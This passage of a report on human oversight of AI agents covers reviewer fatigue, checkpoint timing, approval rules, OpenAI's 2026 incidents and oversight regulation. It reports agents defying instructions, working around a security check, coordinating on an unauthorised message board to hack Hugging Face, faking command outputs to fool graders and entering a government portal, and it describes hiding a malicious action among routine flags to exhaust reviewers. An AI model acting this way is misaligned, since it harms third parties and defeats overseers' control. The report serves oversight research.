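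|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the model, safety therefore rises and then falls as the reviewer sees more actions. Turan assumed that the reviewer would tire, and chose how fast, without observing anyone review the 125 actions. Starting with a perfect reviewer is optimistic, though the model also leaves out any recovery during breaks.

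The 64% is not a good target either. By Turan's labels, 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous, but in ordinary work dangerous actions are rare and most flags are false alarms. The best share to send to a reviewer is therefore probably far lower.

The model is more useful as a warning about how developers tune monitors. Turan weighted a missed action that should have been blocked 50 times as heavily as a false alarm. With that weighting and a reviewer who never tires, the best-scoring policy was to send almost everything to the reviewer. A developer who tests only the monitor could easily choose this setting and overload the reviewer.

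In this model, an extra flag does harm only when it is reviewed before a dangerous one, since later reviews can't affect earlier decisions. A provider's safety staff, who mostly review flags after the event, could therefore start with the most suspicious accounts. The weak flags at the end of the queue would take time to review but wouldn't reduce the number of dangerous actions caught. A user who answers permission prompts can't choose the order, because the agent asks for permission as it works.

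An attacker could exploit that order. Turan simulated one malicious action hidden behind routine ones, with a reviewer whose capacity was 25 reviews. When the monitor flagged 88% of routine actions, 50 routine actions produced 44 reviews, and the reviewer approved the malicious action 40% of the time. When the monitor flagged only 26%, the same 50 actions produced 13 reviews, and the reviewer still caught the attack. At that lower rate, the attacker needed about 100 routine actions before the chance of success started to rise. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Google DeepMind also expects attacks designed to cause approval fatigue.

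Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* by Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), who trained a system to decide whether an AI or a human expert should classify each image. They too simulated the expert, though they based the shape of the accuracy curve on psychological research. The expert warms up before tiring. In one version, accuracy starts at 90%, climbs to 100% and then falls towards 70%. If real reviewers behave like this, someone who sees only a handful of flags a day may never reach their best. Bainbridge had a similar worry about operators who lack practice.

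Measurements from real work suggest the same thing, but they don't show how review quality changes with the number of flags. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, though fatigue may not have been the only reason. In medicine, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites a finding that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many such alerts are clinically irrelevant, so a good doctor would override a lot of them.

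Real users can also turn the prompts off, an option that neither model includes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, and user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users choose this setting because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 of the 105, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files.

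### A worked example

The trade-off is easier to follow hour by hour. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a monitor sends a reviewer the *n* most suspicious actions each hour, and these include a share 1 − e^(−n/25) of all the dangerous ones. The share rises quickly at first because the most obvious dangers come at the top of the list. The reviewer's catch rate falls with the workload and equals 0.9 − 0.008n. The share of dangerous actions that the reviewer stops is then

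S(n) = (1 − e^(−n/25)) × (0.9 − 0.008n).

The last column shows the result if the reviewer tires half as fast, with a catch rate of 0.9 − 0.004n.

| Flags an hour | Dangerous actions that reach the reviewer | Catch rate | Dangerous actions stopped | Stopped with slower fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 82% | 27% | 28% |
| 25 | 63% | 70% | 44% | 51% |
| 35 | 75% | 62% | 47% | 57% |
| 50 | 86% | 50% | 43% | 61% |
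| 100 | 98% | 10% | 10% | 49% |

The share of dangerous actions stopped is highest when a reviewer gets about 35 flags an hour. At that point, one more flag an hour shows the reviewer another 1% of the dangerous actions. The reviewer stops 62% of those, which adds about 0.6 percentage points to the share stopped. But the extra flag also lowers the catch rate by 0.8 points on the 75% the reviewer was already seeing, which subtracts about 0.6 points. Beyond 35, each extra flag reduces the share stopped.

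With slower fatigue, the best number is about 52 flags an hour, and the reviewer stops 61% of the dangerous actions. If fatigue slows by half again, the best number is about 70, and the reviewer stops 71%. The curve is fairly flat near its top, so an organisation doesn't need to find the exact number. In the original case, anything between 25 and 50 flags an hour gives a result within four percentage points of the best. At 100 flags an hour, almost all dangerous actions reach the reviewer, who approves nine in ten of them.

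A monitor that ranks actions better can help even more than a reviewer who tires less. If flagging n actions an hour caught a share 1 − e^(−n/10) of all dangerous actions, the original reviewer would do best with about 23 flags an hour and would stop 64% of the dangerous actions. An organisation could measure how workload affects its own reviewers by varying the number of flags they receive and planting harmless test cases among them.

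### How often to check a long task

A user with one agent and one long task faces a smaller version of the problem. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (*When Should Users Check?*, 2025) looked for the checkpoints that would take the least time overall. They first watched eight people supervise three agents and repeatedly saw the person check the result and, if it was wrong, go back through the steps to find the mistake, tell the agent how to correct it and wait while the agent redid the work.

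Each part has a cost in seconds. If the user last confirmed step *i* and the next checkpoint is at step *j*, the expected time to finish is

T(i, j) = cⱼ + P(no error) × V(j) + Σₘ P(first error at m) × [D(i+1, m) + fₘ + R(m, j) + V(m−1)].

Here cⱼ is the time to confirm step *j*, D is the time to inspect the steps up to the first error at *m*, fₘ is the time to explain the correction, and R is the time the agent needs to redo steps *m* to *j*. V is the shortest expected time for the rest of the task from a given step. The rule is to choose the *j* with the lowest total. A program computes this backwards from the last step, where the user always checks.

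The researchers estimate that each step of a 12-step image-editing task succeeds 91% of the time, so the whole task succeeds only 0.91¹² ≈ 32% of the time. If the agent makes its first mistake at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to repeat 11 steps, which takes 110 seconds at 10 seconds a step. With a check after step 4, it repeats three steps in 30 seconds, but the user has to make a few extra confirmations. In a simulated 16-step task, the rule placed a check after nearly every step when each step succeeded 70% of the time or less, but only one check, at the end, when each step succeeded 99% of the time.

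Zhou and colleagues tested the rule with 48 people who supervised simulated agents on shopping, image editing and cooking-game tasks. Average time fell from 264.7 seconds with one check at the end to 228.9 seconds with checks along the way, a saving of about 14%. The saving was about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle. When it came late, the extra checks increased the time by 4.5%. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the extra checks.

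These averages appear to cover only tasks that contained a mistake. In a task without one, extra checks just add time, so the saving over a normal week would be smaller.

The rule also assumes that people recognise a mistake whenever they check, but in the first study they missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Because the rule takes only time into account, it calls for less frequent checks as agents improve, even just before a payment that nobody can reverse. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding compulsory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is, but they leave the harm done by serious errors to future work.

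### Rules that users write in advance

Users could also see fewer prompts by making some decisions in advance. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who did not work in software, after preregistering the analysis plan. Each participant supervised an agent through the same simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were needed for the user's tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages without being asked.

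One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a model allowed eight actions automatically and referred ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. People in the third group set four rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

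| | Approve every action | Automated review, then ask | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group who answered every prompt (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated-review group, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Every group completed most of the required actions. The rate was 94.1% for the group who answered every prompt and 96.9% for the automated-review group. It was also high for the people who wrote rules, although their "never" rules stopped 11 required actions.

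Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so 199 of the 245 overreach actions in this group came back to them as prompts, and they approved 133 of those. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule, and "never" rules blocked the other 31. Even for private information, where "never" would have stopped all the overreach without blocking any required action, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". They couldn't know in advance what "never" would block, so wanting to see each case was reasonable.

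People with rules approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, while people who answered every prompt approved 40%. The reason for this difference isn't clear. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since people with rules had fewer prompts. Choosing "ask" may have made them feel that the protection was already working, but Yan's data can't show this. The groups also saw different prompts, because people with rules weren't asked about actions they had set to "never". Late in recruitment, Yan assigned new participants only to the rules group, but the result was similar among those who joined before that change.

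Participants may also have welcomed some of the overreach. Of the 34 people who answered every prompt, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Others seem to have changed their minds. Before the task, participants had said whether they would want actions like these. In 56 cases, someone with an "ask" rule had answered "never", and in 24 of those they later approved the action.

The rules took about 31 seconds to write and saved about 44 seconds of answering prompts. The net saving of 13 seconds over a single short day was too small to distinguish from chance. If people kept the same rules for months, they would save more time but also approve more overreach.

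The group that answered every prompt still did far better than Anthropic's testers, who blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. The two studies used different people and different kinds of danger, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But Yan's prompts described each action in a short sentence that gave the amount or the recipient, while a coding prompt may show a long command, so the number of flags a person can handle probably depends a good deal on how the flags are written.

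### Severity, reversibility and uncertainty

If a reviewer can judge only a limited number of actions well, the system has to choose which ones to flag. It could flag actions that might do serious harm, actions the user can't undo, or actions where the agent is likely to be wrong. The invented example below compares these rules. The severity rule flags any action involving more than £100, and the uncertainty rule flags any action with at least a 10% chance of being a mistake.

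| Proposed action | Chance of a mistake | Loss left after undoing it | Expected loss | Rules that would ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 200 emails to another folder | 20% | £1 | £0.20 | Uncertainty |
| Book a £300 hotel with free cancellation | 10% | £2 | £0.20 | Severity, uncertainty |
| Permanently delete an old draft | 2% | £5 | £0.10 | Reversibility |
| Pay a supplier £4,800 | 1% | £4,800 | £48 | Severity, reversibility |

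The payment matters far more than the rest put together, and the uncertainty rule misses it. The other two rules catch it but each adds a prompt of little value. A system that combined all three would ask when

q × L × c > a,

where *q* is the chance of a mistake, *L* is the loss that remains after undoing it, *c* is the chance that the person would catch it and *a* is the cost of asking, including the attention it takes from later prompts. If the person catches half of all mistakes and each prompt costs £1, asking about the payment is worth £24 and asking about any of the others is worth 10p or less.

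Severity is the easiest of these to turn into a fixed rule. Operator's confirmations, watch mode and refusals worked roughly this way. But a broad category can't separate wanted actions from unwanted ones. In Yan's study, "spend money" covered both the airport ride the user had requested and the lounge pass they hadn't. Salerno and colleagues found that software practitioners also consider whether a request fits the task and where the agent is running. Stopping an action can also cause harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts* mentions an alert that came close to blocking prescriptions outright and caused clinically important delays in treatment.

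Having an agent ask when it is uncertain suits choices that depend on the user's taste or on missing information, and participants in the dark-pattern study wanted agents to ask more often in such cases. It is a poor defence against injections, because a hijacked agent may be confident in its actions. An agent's stated confidence is also unreliable, as the desktop agent that never declared failure showed. Zhou and colleagues suggest estimating the chance of success from records instead. If an agent has completed a type of step 9 times out of 10, the estimate is 90%, and after one more failure it falls to 9 out of 11, or 82%. The records need to come from checked results, since a tired user's approval doesn't show that the step was right.

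Reversibility depends on the situation as much as on the action. Deleting a file is harmless if there is a backup. Reading someone's bank transactions can't be undone, even though it changes nothing on the screen. Users also have to notice a mistake before they can reverse it. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown in which the user can cancel the action, and a way to undo it afterwards. This would avoid many prompts, but if the user is away from the screen, a countdown amounts to automatic approval.

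## OpenAI's 2026 incidents and the delay before people knew

Limiting the number of flags helps only if a monitor raises the important ones in time for someone to act. In three incidents OpenAI disclosed in 2026, agents running inside the company did things nobody had approved. OpenAI was both the provider and the user, so its own researchers and security staff were the people who should have caught the problem.

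| | Long-horizon model | Hugging Face attack | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's action | During internal use; dates not published | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| First alert | Not published | 27 June, about earlier activity by agents in the same kind of test | None in the published timeline |
| First people to understand it | OpenAI staff; date not published | OpenAI's responders, 20 July | OpenAI's security team, by 12 August |
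| Decision | Pause internal use, then restore it with new safeguards | Stop the tests and shut down the main model | Notify the Australian agency on 10 September |

### The long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. When OpenAI gave limited internal access to the model, it behaved in ways that the company's earlier tests had not revealed.

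In one case, OpenAI had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's instructions asked for results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. Earlier models had given up when their restricted environment stopped them from publishing, but this one kept trying for an hour and succeeded.

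An hour would have been long enough for a person to step in. OpenAI says it was monitoring the model's use but doesn't say whether an alert went off during that hour or when an employee first noticed the post, so the delay can't be calculated.

In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to a problem. A security check blocked the first attempt, and the model then worked around the check. It explained what it was doing in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, so a person reading along could have understood it. A monitor that scored each action separately might have missed it, for the same reason it misses a click farm.

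OpenAI paused internal use of the model after incidents like these. It restored limited access several weeks before it published its account on 20 July.

### Alerts before and after the Hugging Face attack

On the day that account appeared, OpenAI's security staff were discovering a much larger problem. Agents in ExploitGym, an internal test of hacking skills, had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had shared an unauthorised message board, and that 700 of them had joined the attack.

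OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes three alerts, two of them before the attack.

| Alert | What the responders learned | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June: agents were scanning the internal network | The agents belonged to an ExploitGym test and were using a software server as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July: the same server had failed | Agents had taken administrator control of it | Take it offline, rebuild it with new restrictions and resume hacking tests on 7 July |
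| 19 July: unusual requests involved accounts linked to the server | An ExploitGym test was responsible, and the next day's evidence connected it to Hugging Face | Stop the tests, then shut down the main model |

There was an alert two weeks before the attack, and the people who read it identified the message board. Their decision may have seemed sensible at the time, because a test of hacking skills can be expected to produce activity that looks like hacking. Similarly, some participants in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues exposed a defect but didn't recognise it as one.

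OpenAI had even earlier evidence from around 26 May, when an internal team saw an agent use a message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission. But when the server failed in July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Staff had seen most of the warning signs, but apparently nobody with the authority to act had connected them.

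Even people who study AI risk could underestimate such signs. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one investigator recalls hearing that agents had been "leaving notes" for each other and thinking it might be a garbled report of something routine.

The first confirmed leak of data from Hugging Face's systems came at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

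The third alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's own systems. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of those credentials. OpenAI took about nine days from the first leak to realise that its own agents were probably responsible.

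This account of the alerts comes almost entirely from OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, a period that contains none of the three alerts. Greenblatt (2026) adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and of its own investigation.

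OpenAI's report includes embarrassing details, and the company concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warnings.

### Following 1,200 agents live

The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files during the week that METR and Redwood studied, or about seven a minute, day and night. Nobody could have followed them all live. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 194 hours to look through them, or 24 eight-hour working days.

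A person could still have noticed the problem from a small part of it. More than 50 agents posted within a few hours of the first message on 8 July, more than two days before the first leak from Hugging Face. An early note from May, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!", shows that agents that should have been working separately were already asking each other for help. Greenblatt also reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and were mostly trying to fool the program that scored their work.

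No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and OpenAI later found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. It also found that agents were more likely to join the board when they had more time to reason. These findings suggest that reviewers would have been much more likely to find the board by sampling only long runs on unsolved tasks than by sampling at random.

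In more than 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that the investigators received, agents had deliberately faked the output of a command. All the fakes they saw were obvious tests. OpenAI says that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both accounts may be true, since a log can accurately store an output that an agent has faked, but a reviewer who takes every output in an intact log as true can still be misled.

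### The Medicare portal

The Medicare incident involved far less activity. OpenAI had asked an experimental model to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. According to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), the model had trouble finding the figures and took unauthorised actions to get data that wasn't public. It entered a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened patients' records.

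Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament in November.

| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | 19 June, 4–5 am (18 June in the United States) | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 12 August | 54 |
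| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September, 2.42 am | 83 |
| Agency staff see the email | 11 September, 2.12 pm | 84 |
| Agency takes the portal offline | 15 September, 6 pm | 88 |
| Prime minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 92 |
| Prime minister announces it | 24 September | 97 |

OpenAI gave notice 84 days after the event, counting from the American date. The timeline lists no alert in June at either OpenAI or Services Australia.

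One person could easily have followed this agent live. It entered the portal in the late morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI's security team works. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the portal had clearly been telling the agent "no". A reviewer who saw the agent continue after those refusals would have had good reason to stop it. Knowing which agent to watch was harder. OpenAI found this case only after the Hugging Face attack, in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

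OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell the agency. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports the company's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was necessary, but OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning while it continued. In the Hugging Face case, it contacted the company on the same day it found the stolen credentials. Until the Australian agency knew about the flaw, it had no reason to take the portal offline, and another attacker could have used the same flaw.

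The way OpenAI gave notice added to the delay. It sent the email to an address for security tips from the public, and Services Australia first saw it nearly 36 hours later, during a daily check. Staff then took four more days to confirm the flaw and take the portal offline. They rated the incident "low" in impact, which may partly explain why news of it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

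OpenAI's account was still unreliable after the extra month. In its email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, and a briefing for the minister on 18 September repeated this. By the end of September, according to A News, OpenAI said the model had accessed credentials, internal files and statistics.

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, apologises for the access and says the company should have handled its response better.

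### Who can pause a run

OpenAI added two kinds of monitoring. The first, for the long-horizon model, checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user. The user can then see which actions the model took and where the monitor intervened, and let the model continue if the alarm was false.

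This gives the user much more context than a prompt about one command. But the user wants the task finished, and the evidence from permission prompts suggests that many people will click to continue. OpenAI doesn't report how often users restart a paused session or how often they are right to do so. It deliberately made the monitor cautious at first and has since tuned it to interrupt less.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity, but it gives no numbers. In one miss, which a reviewer could reasonably call serious, the model issued a command to end every process it could on the machine it was using, and the command did no damage only because it timed out.

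The second kind of monitoring covers training and tests, where the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare access happened. Until then, OpenAI had mostly monitored its employees' use of coding agents. The expanded monitors check a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of problems such as deception, data theft and attempts to get around security. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page someone who can end the experiment, at any hour.

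OpenAI now expects the safety, security and research staff who receive a page to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Before the attack, a suspicious test continued unless someone decided to stop it. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers, much as Copilot Studio ends a run at its deadline.

The rule would have allowed at most 30 minutes to notify staff of the 19 July alert and another 30 for the decision, so staff should have paused the tests by 13:03. OpenAI's timeline has the agents reading the 956 secrets at 14:43, so the rule could have prevented real damage.

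It is less clear whether the new rule would have led staff to pause the test on 27 June. The alert was genuine, so they should have paused it, but people who expect a hacking test to scan the network could still have decided within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI is therefore also defining which behaviours require escalation, including attempts to get past security limits and unauthorised coordination between agents. A written rule about coordination would have saved the on-call staff from having to work out for themselves why the message board mattered.

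OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, and that Auto-review would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Both claims are based on an incident the company had already studied in detail, and it doesn't publish the monitor's false alarm rate. Even a rate of one in a million runs would produce 1,000 false alarms per billion runs, which would take staff 500 hours to review at 30 minutes each. OpenAI also doesn't describe what a paged employee sees first, which could largely determine whether 30 minutes is enough.

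Stopping one run is also easier than stopping a model. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the family of models behind the attack had shut down. But OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down another saved version found in the meantime. It is now building tools to halt every test that is of a given type or uses a given agent. Its new response plan is also meant to specify who may pause work, who coordinates notice to the people affected and who approves a restart.

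### What is left to decide after the action

Pausing an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. OpenAI quickly closed the contest entry its model had posted on GitHub, but other participants had already read it and used the method. Six later record-setting entries cite it. After other actions, more of the damage can still be limited, and someone has to decide how.

Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, studied that choice. They define harm recovery as moving a computer from a harmful state to a safe one in the way that people would prefer. A recovery is a sequence of states and actions, τ, that starts in the harmful state, and a reward R(τ) measures how well people think it went. The agent should follow the policy π that gives

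maximum expected R(τ), provided that τ ends in a safe state.

Most of the difficulty is in R, because several recovery plans may lead to safety but have different drawbacks. To find out what people value in a plan, the researchers had a language model write 775 accounts of harm caused by computer-use agents, along with possible recovery plans. Twenty people with programming skills compared pairs of plans and explained their choices. The researchers used 40 of these explanations to draw up a rubric of eight qualities, each rated from 1 to 5.

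In one of their test cases, an agent posts a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a company's general chat channel instead of the accounting team's private one. The questions below, written for illustration, apply the rubric to that case.

| Quality | Question about a recovery plan |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Does it deal with the message, the file's permissions and any copies? |
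| Focus | Does it leave everything else in the channel alone? |
| Likelihood of success | Will deleting the message really end people's access? |
| Speed | How long will the whole plan take? |
| Long-term resolution | Will it stop the agent from making the same mistake next month? |
| Side harms | Could it lock out accountants who need the file? |
| Communication | Does it tell the employees whose details leaked? |
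| Autonomy | Does it consult the user about the choices? |

The researchers then collected 1,150 comparisons from 230 people, who rated both plans on the rubric and chose one. They estimated how each quality affected the choice with a logistic regression,

Pr(chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₈x₈)),

where each *x* is a rating and each β shows how strongly that quality raises or lowers the chance of being chosen when the others stay the same. Speed and focus raised it. Comprehensiveness lowered it, and the other five qualities had no consistent effect overall. Their importance varied with the situation, however. Communication and autonomy, for instance, counted for more in scenarios about mental health support.

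People often disagreed about which plan was better. Two people rated each of 150 pairs, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.15. If people chose each plan about half the time, they agreed on about 57.5% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real differences in what people value, though careless reading of long descriptions may also contribute. Either way, an agent that follows the average preference will often choose a plan its own user would have rejected, which is a good reason to show the user the options when there is time.

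The raters' preference for quick, narrow fixes looks risky after a security breach. OpenAI made such a fix after the server failure of 5 July. It rebuilt the server, blocked the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests within two days. Agents reached the internet again the next day. A more comprehensive response would have taken longer and would probably have scored worse with these raters, who were reading about invented incidents and would not be affected by the outcome.

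Li and colleagues also tested whether human preferences could improve an agent's recoveries. Their benchmark, BackBench, has 50 Linux desktop tasks in which the harm has already happened, and the agent gets either 15 or 50 steps to repair it. They compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 working directly with two systems in which a model first proposed several plans. One system used a second model to choose among the plans with the rubric, and the other used a small model trained on the 1,150 comparisons. People then compared the completed recoveries in pairs.

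The researchers converted these judgements into ratings like those in chess, where a lead of *d* points means a chance of being preferred of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

The system with the rubric scored 75 points above Claude alone, which means people would prefer its recovery about 61% of the time. The trained model scored 120 points above Claude, which corresponds to a preference rate of about 67%. Both gains were statistically significant, and they were largest when the agent had only 15 steps. These scores measure people's preferences and don't establish that the preferred recoveries removed more of the harm.

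Some harm can't be repaired. Deleting the message about the spreadsheet doesn't make colleagues forget what they read, and someone still has to decide whether to tell the people whose details it contained. Li and colleagues also assume in every BackBench task that a separate system has already recognised the harm. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to recognise it.

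## Legal duties and proposals for effective human review

After its 2026 incidents, OpenAI decided for itself who may pause a test and how quickly. In the European Union, companies will have less freedom over AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, because Article 14 requires them to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Singapore has published more specific, non-binding advice on agents. Researchers have proposed further measures, such as asking reviewers to state their reasons before they approve an important action.

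### What Article 14 requires

Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
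- intervene, or stop the system with a button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The last ability is harder to provide for an agent than for a system that only gives advice, because stopping an agent can leave a task half done.

Article 14 sets duties for the company that puts the system on the market. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months.

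The Act doesn't require a person to approve every action, and it sets no minimum catch rate. Its strictest review rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in camera footage. With some exceptions, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, Article 14 concerns what overseers are able to do, but capable reviewers can still miss errors, as the Magentic-UI studies showed.

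The provision on automation bias is modest too, because people can know about the bias and still give in to it. Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that governance frameworks describe what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether a person can realistically do it at each decision.

### Which agents the Act will cover

The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

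The classification depends mainly on a system's intended purpose, so an agent isn't high-risk merely because it can click and type. An agent that orders groceries isn't high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants probably is. If a company gives a general-purpose agent a high-risk purpose that its maker did not intend, Article 25 makes the company responsible for the maker's duties, including those under Article 14. A company that can't change the agent's approval screen could find those duties difficult to meet.

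The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that make decisions affecting the terms of someone's employment or that evaluate their performance. A payroll agent that cuts people's hours after judging their work would probably be high-risk. One that copies new hours from a signed letter probably would not be, because the Act exempts narrow procedural tasks that pose no significant risk. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people.

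The Act requires the European Commission to publish guidelines with examples of both kinds of use. Employers will need examples that cover agents, because a small change in instructions can move the same agent from one kind of use to the other. An agent told to "enter the hours in the letter" is doing clerical work, but if it is told to "reduce the hours of anyone who missed their targets", it is making a decision about people's jobs.

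### Singapore's advice on when to ask

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, gives more practical advice. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations require human approval in four situations:

- when the stakes are high, as when an agent edits sensitive data
- when the action is irreversible, such as a payment or a sent message
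- when the agent's behaviour is unusual, for example if it opens a database outside its work
- when the action crosses a limit that the user has set, such as a maximum purchase price.

If no reviewer is reachable, or the agent tries a new kind of action that no approval policy covers, the system should deny the action by default.

IMDA also advises that the request be short, make the risk clear and leave out long logs. Tencent's coding agent, for example, explains a complicated command in plain language, including any side effects. IMDA suggests adding a confidence score where useful, but a score from the agent could mislead reviewers, since agents often report success after failing. A reviewer may need only to answer yes or no to a simple action, but may do better to edit a complicated plan. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require a written justification before the reviewer approves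 or rejects.

IMDA recommends logging the agent's actions, decisions and interactions. Organisations should also record whether the agent acted independently or for a particular person, and who delegated authority to it. Organisations can check their reviewers by tracking how often they reject or change the agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers are approving everything without reading it.

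A lack of rejections may also mean that the agent rarely makes mistakes. If 1% of payroll changes are wrong, a perfect reviewer who sees 200 changes still has about a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of finding nothing to reject. Planted errors are a clearer test of the reviewer, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses them should get a break, a different task or more training. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could reuse to judge performance. Reviewers who know that someone is timing them can appear careful by waiting before they click.

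In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, published a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). According to Fintech News Singapore, it concerns agents that act on their own, for instance by initiating payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit applications. According to the law firm Rajah & Tann's summary, *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026), a system using SAFR checks each proposed action and denies it, escalates it to a person, carries it out automatically or observes it. The system keeps a log that people can add to but can't alter without detection.

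SAFR is only a proposal, however. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. According to Fintech News Singapore, MAS made no commitment when asked whether SAFR might become mandatory.

### Four conditions, and a fly that stood in for the rest

IMDA wants requests to be short, but a reviewer also needs enough evidence to judge how the agent reached its result. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, illustrates this with fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists were testing how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex did ordinary laboratory tasks.

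In one task, the agent had to compare fruit flies' speeds with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's, so the answer passed the automatic check. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had worked.

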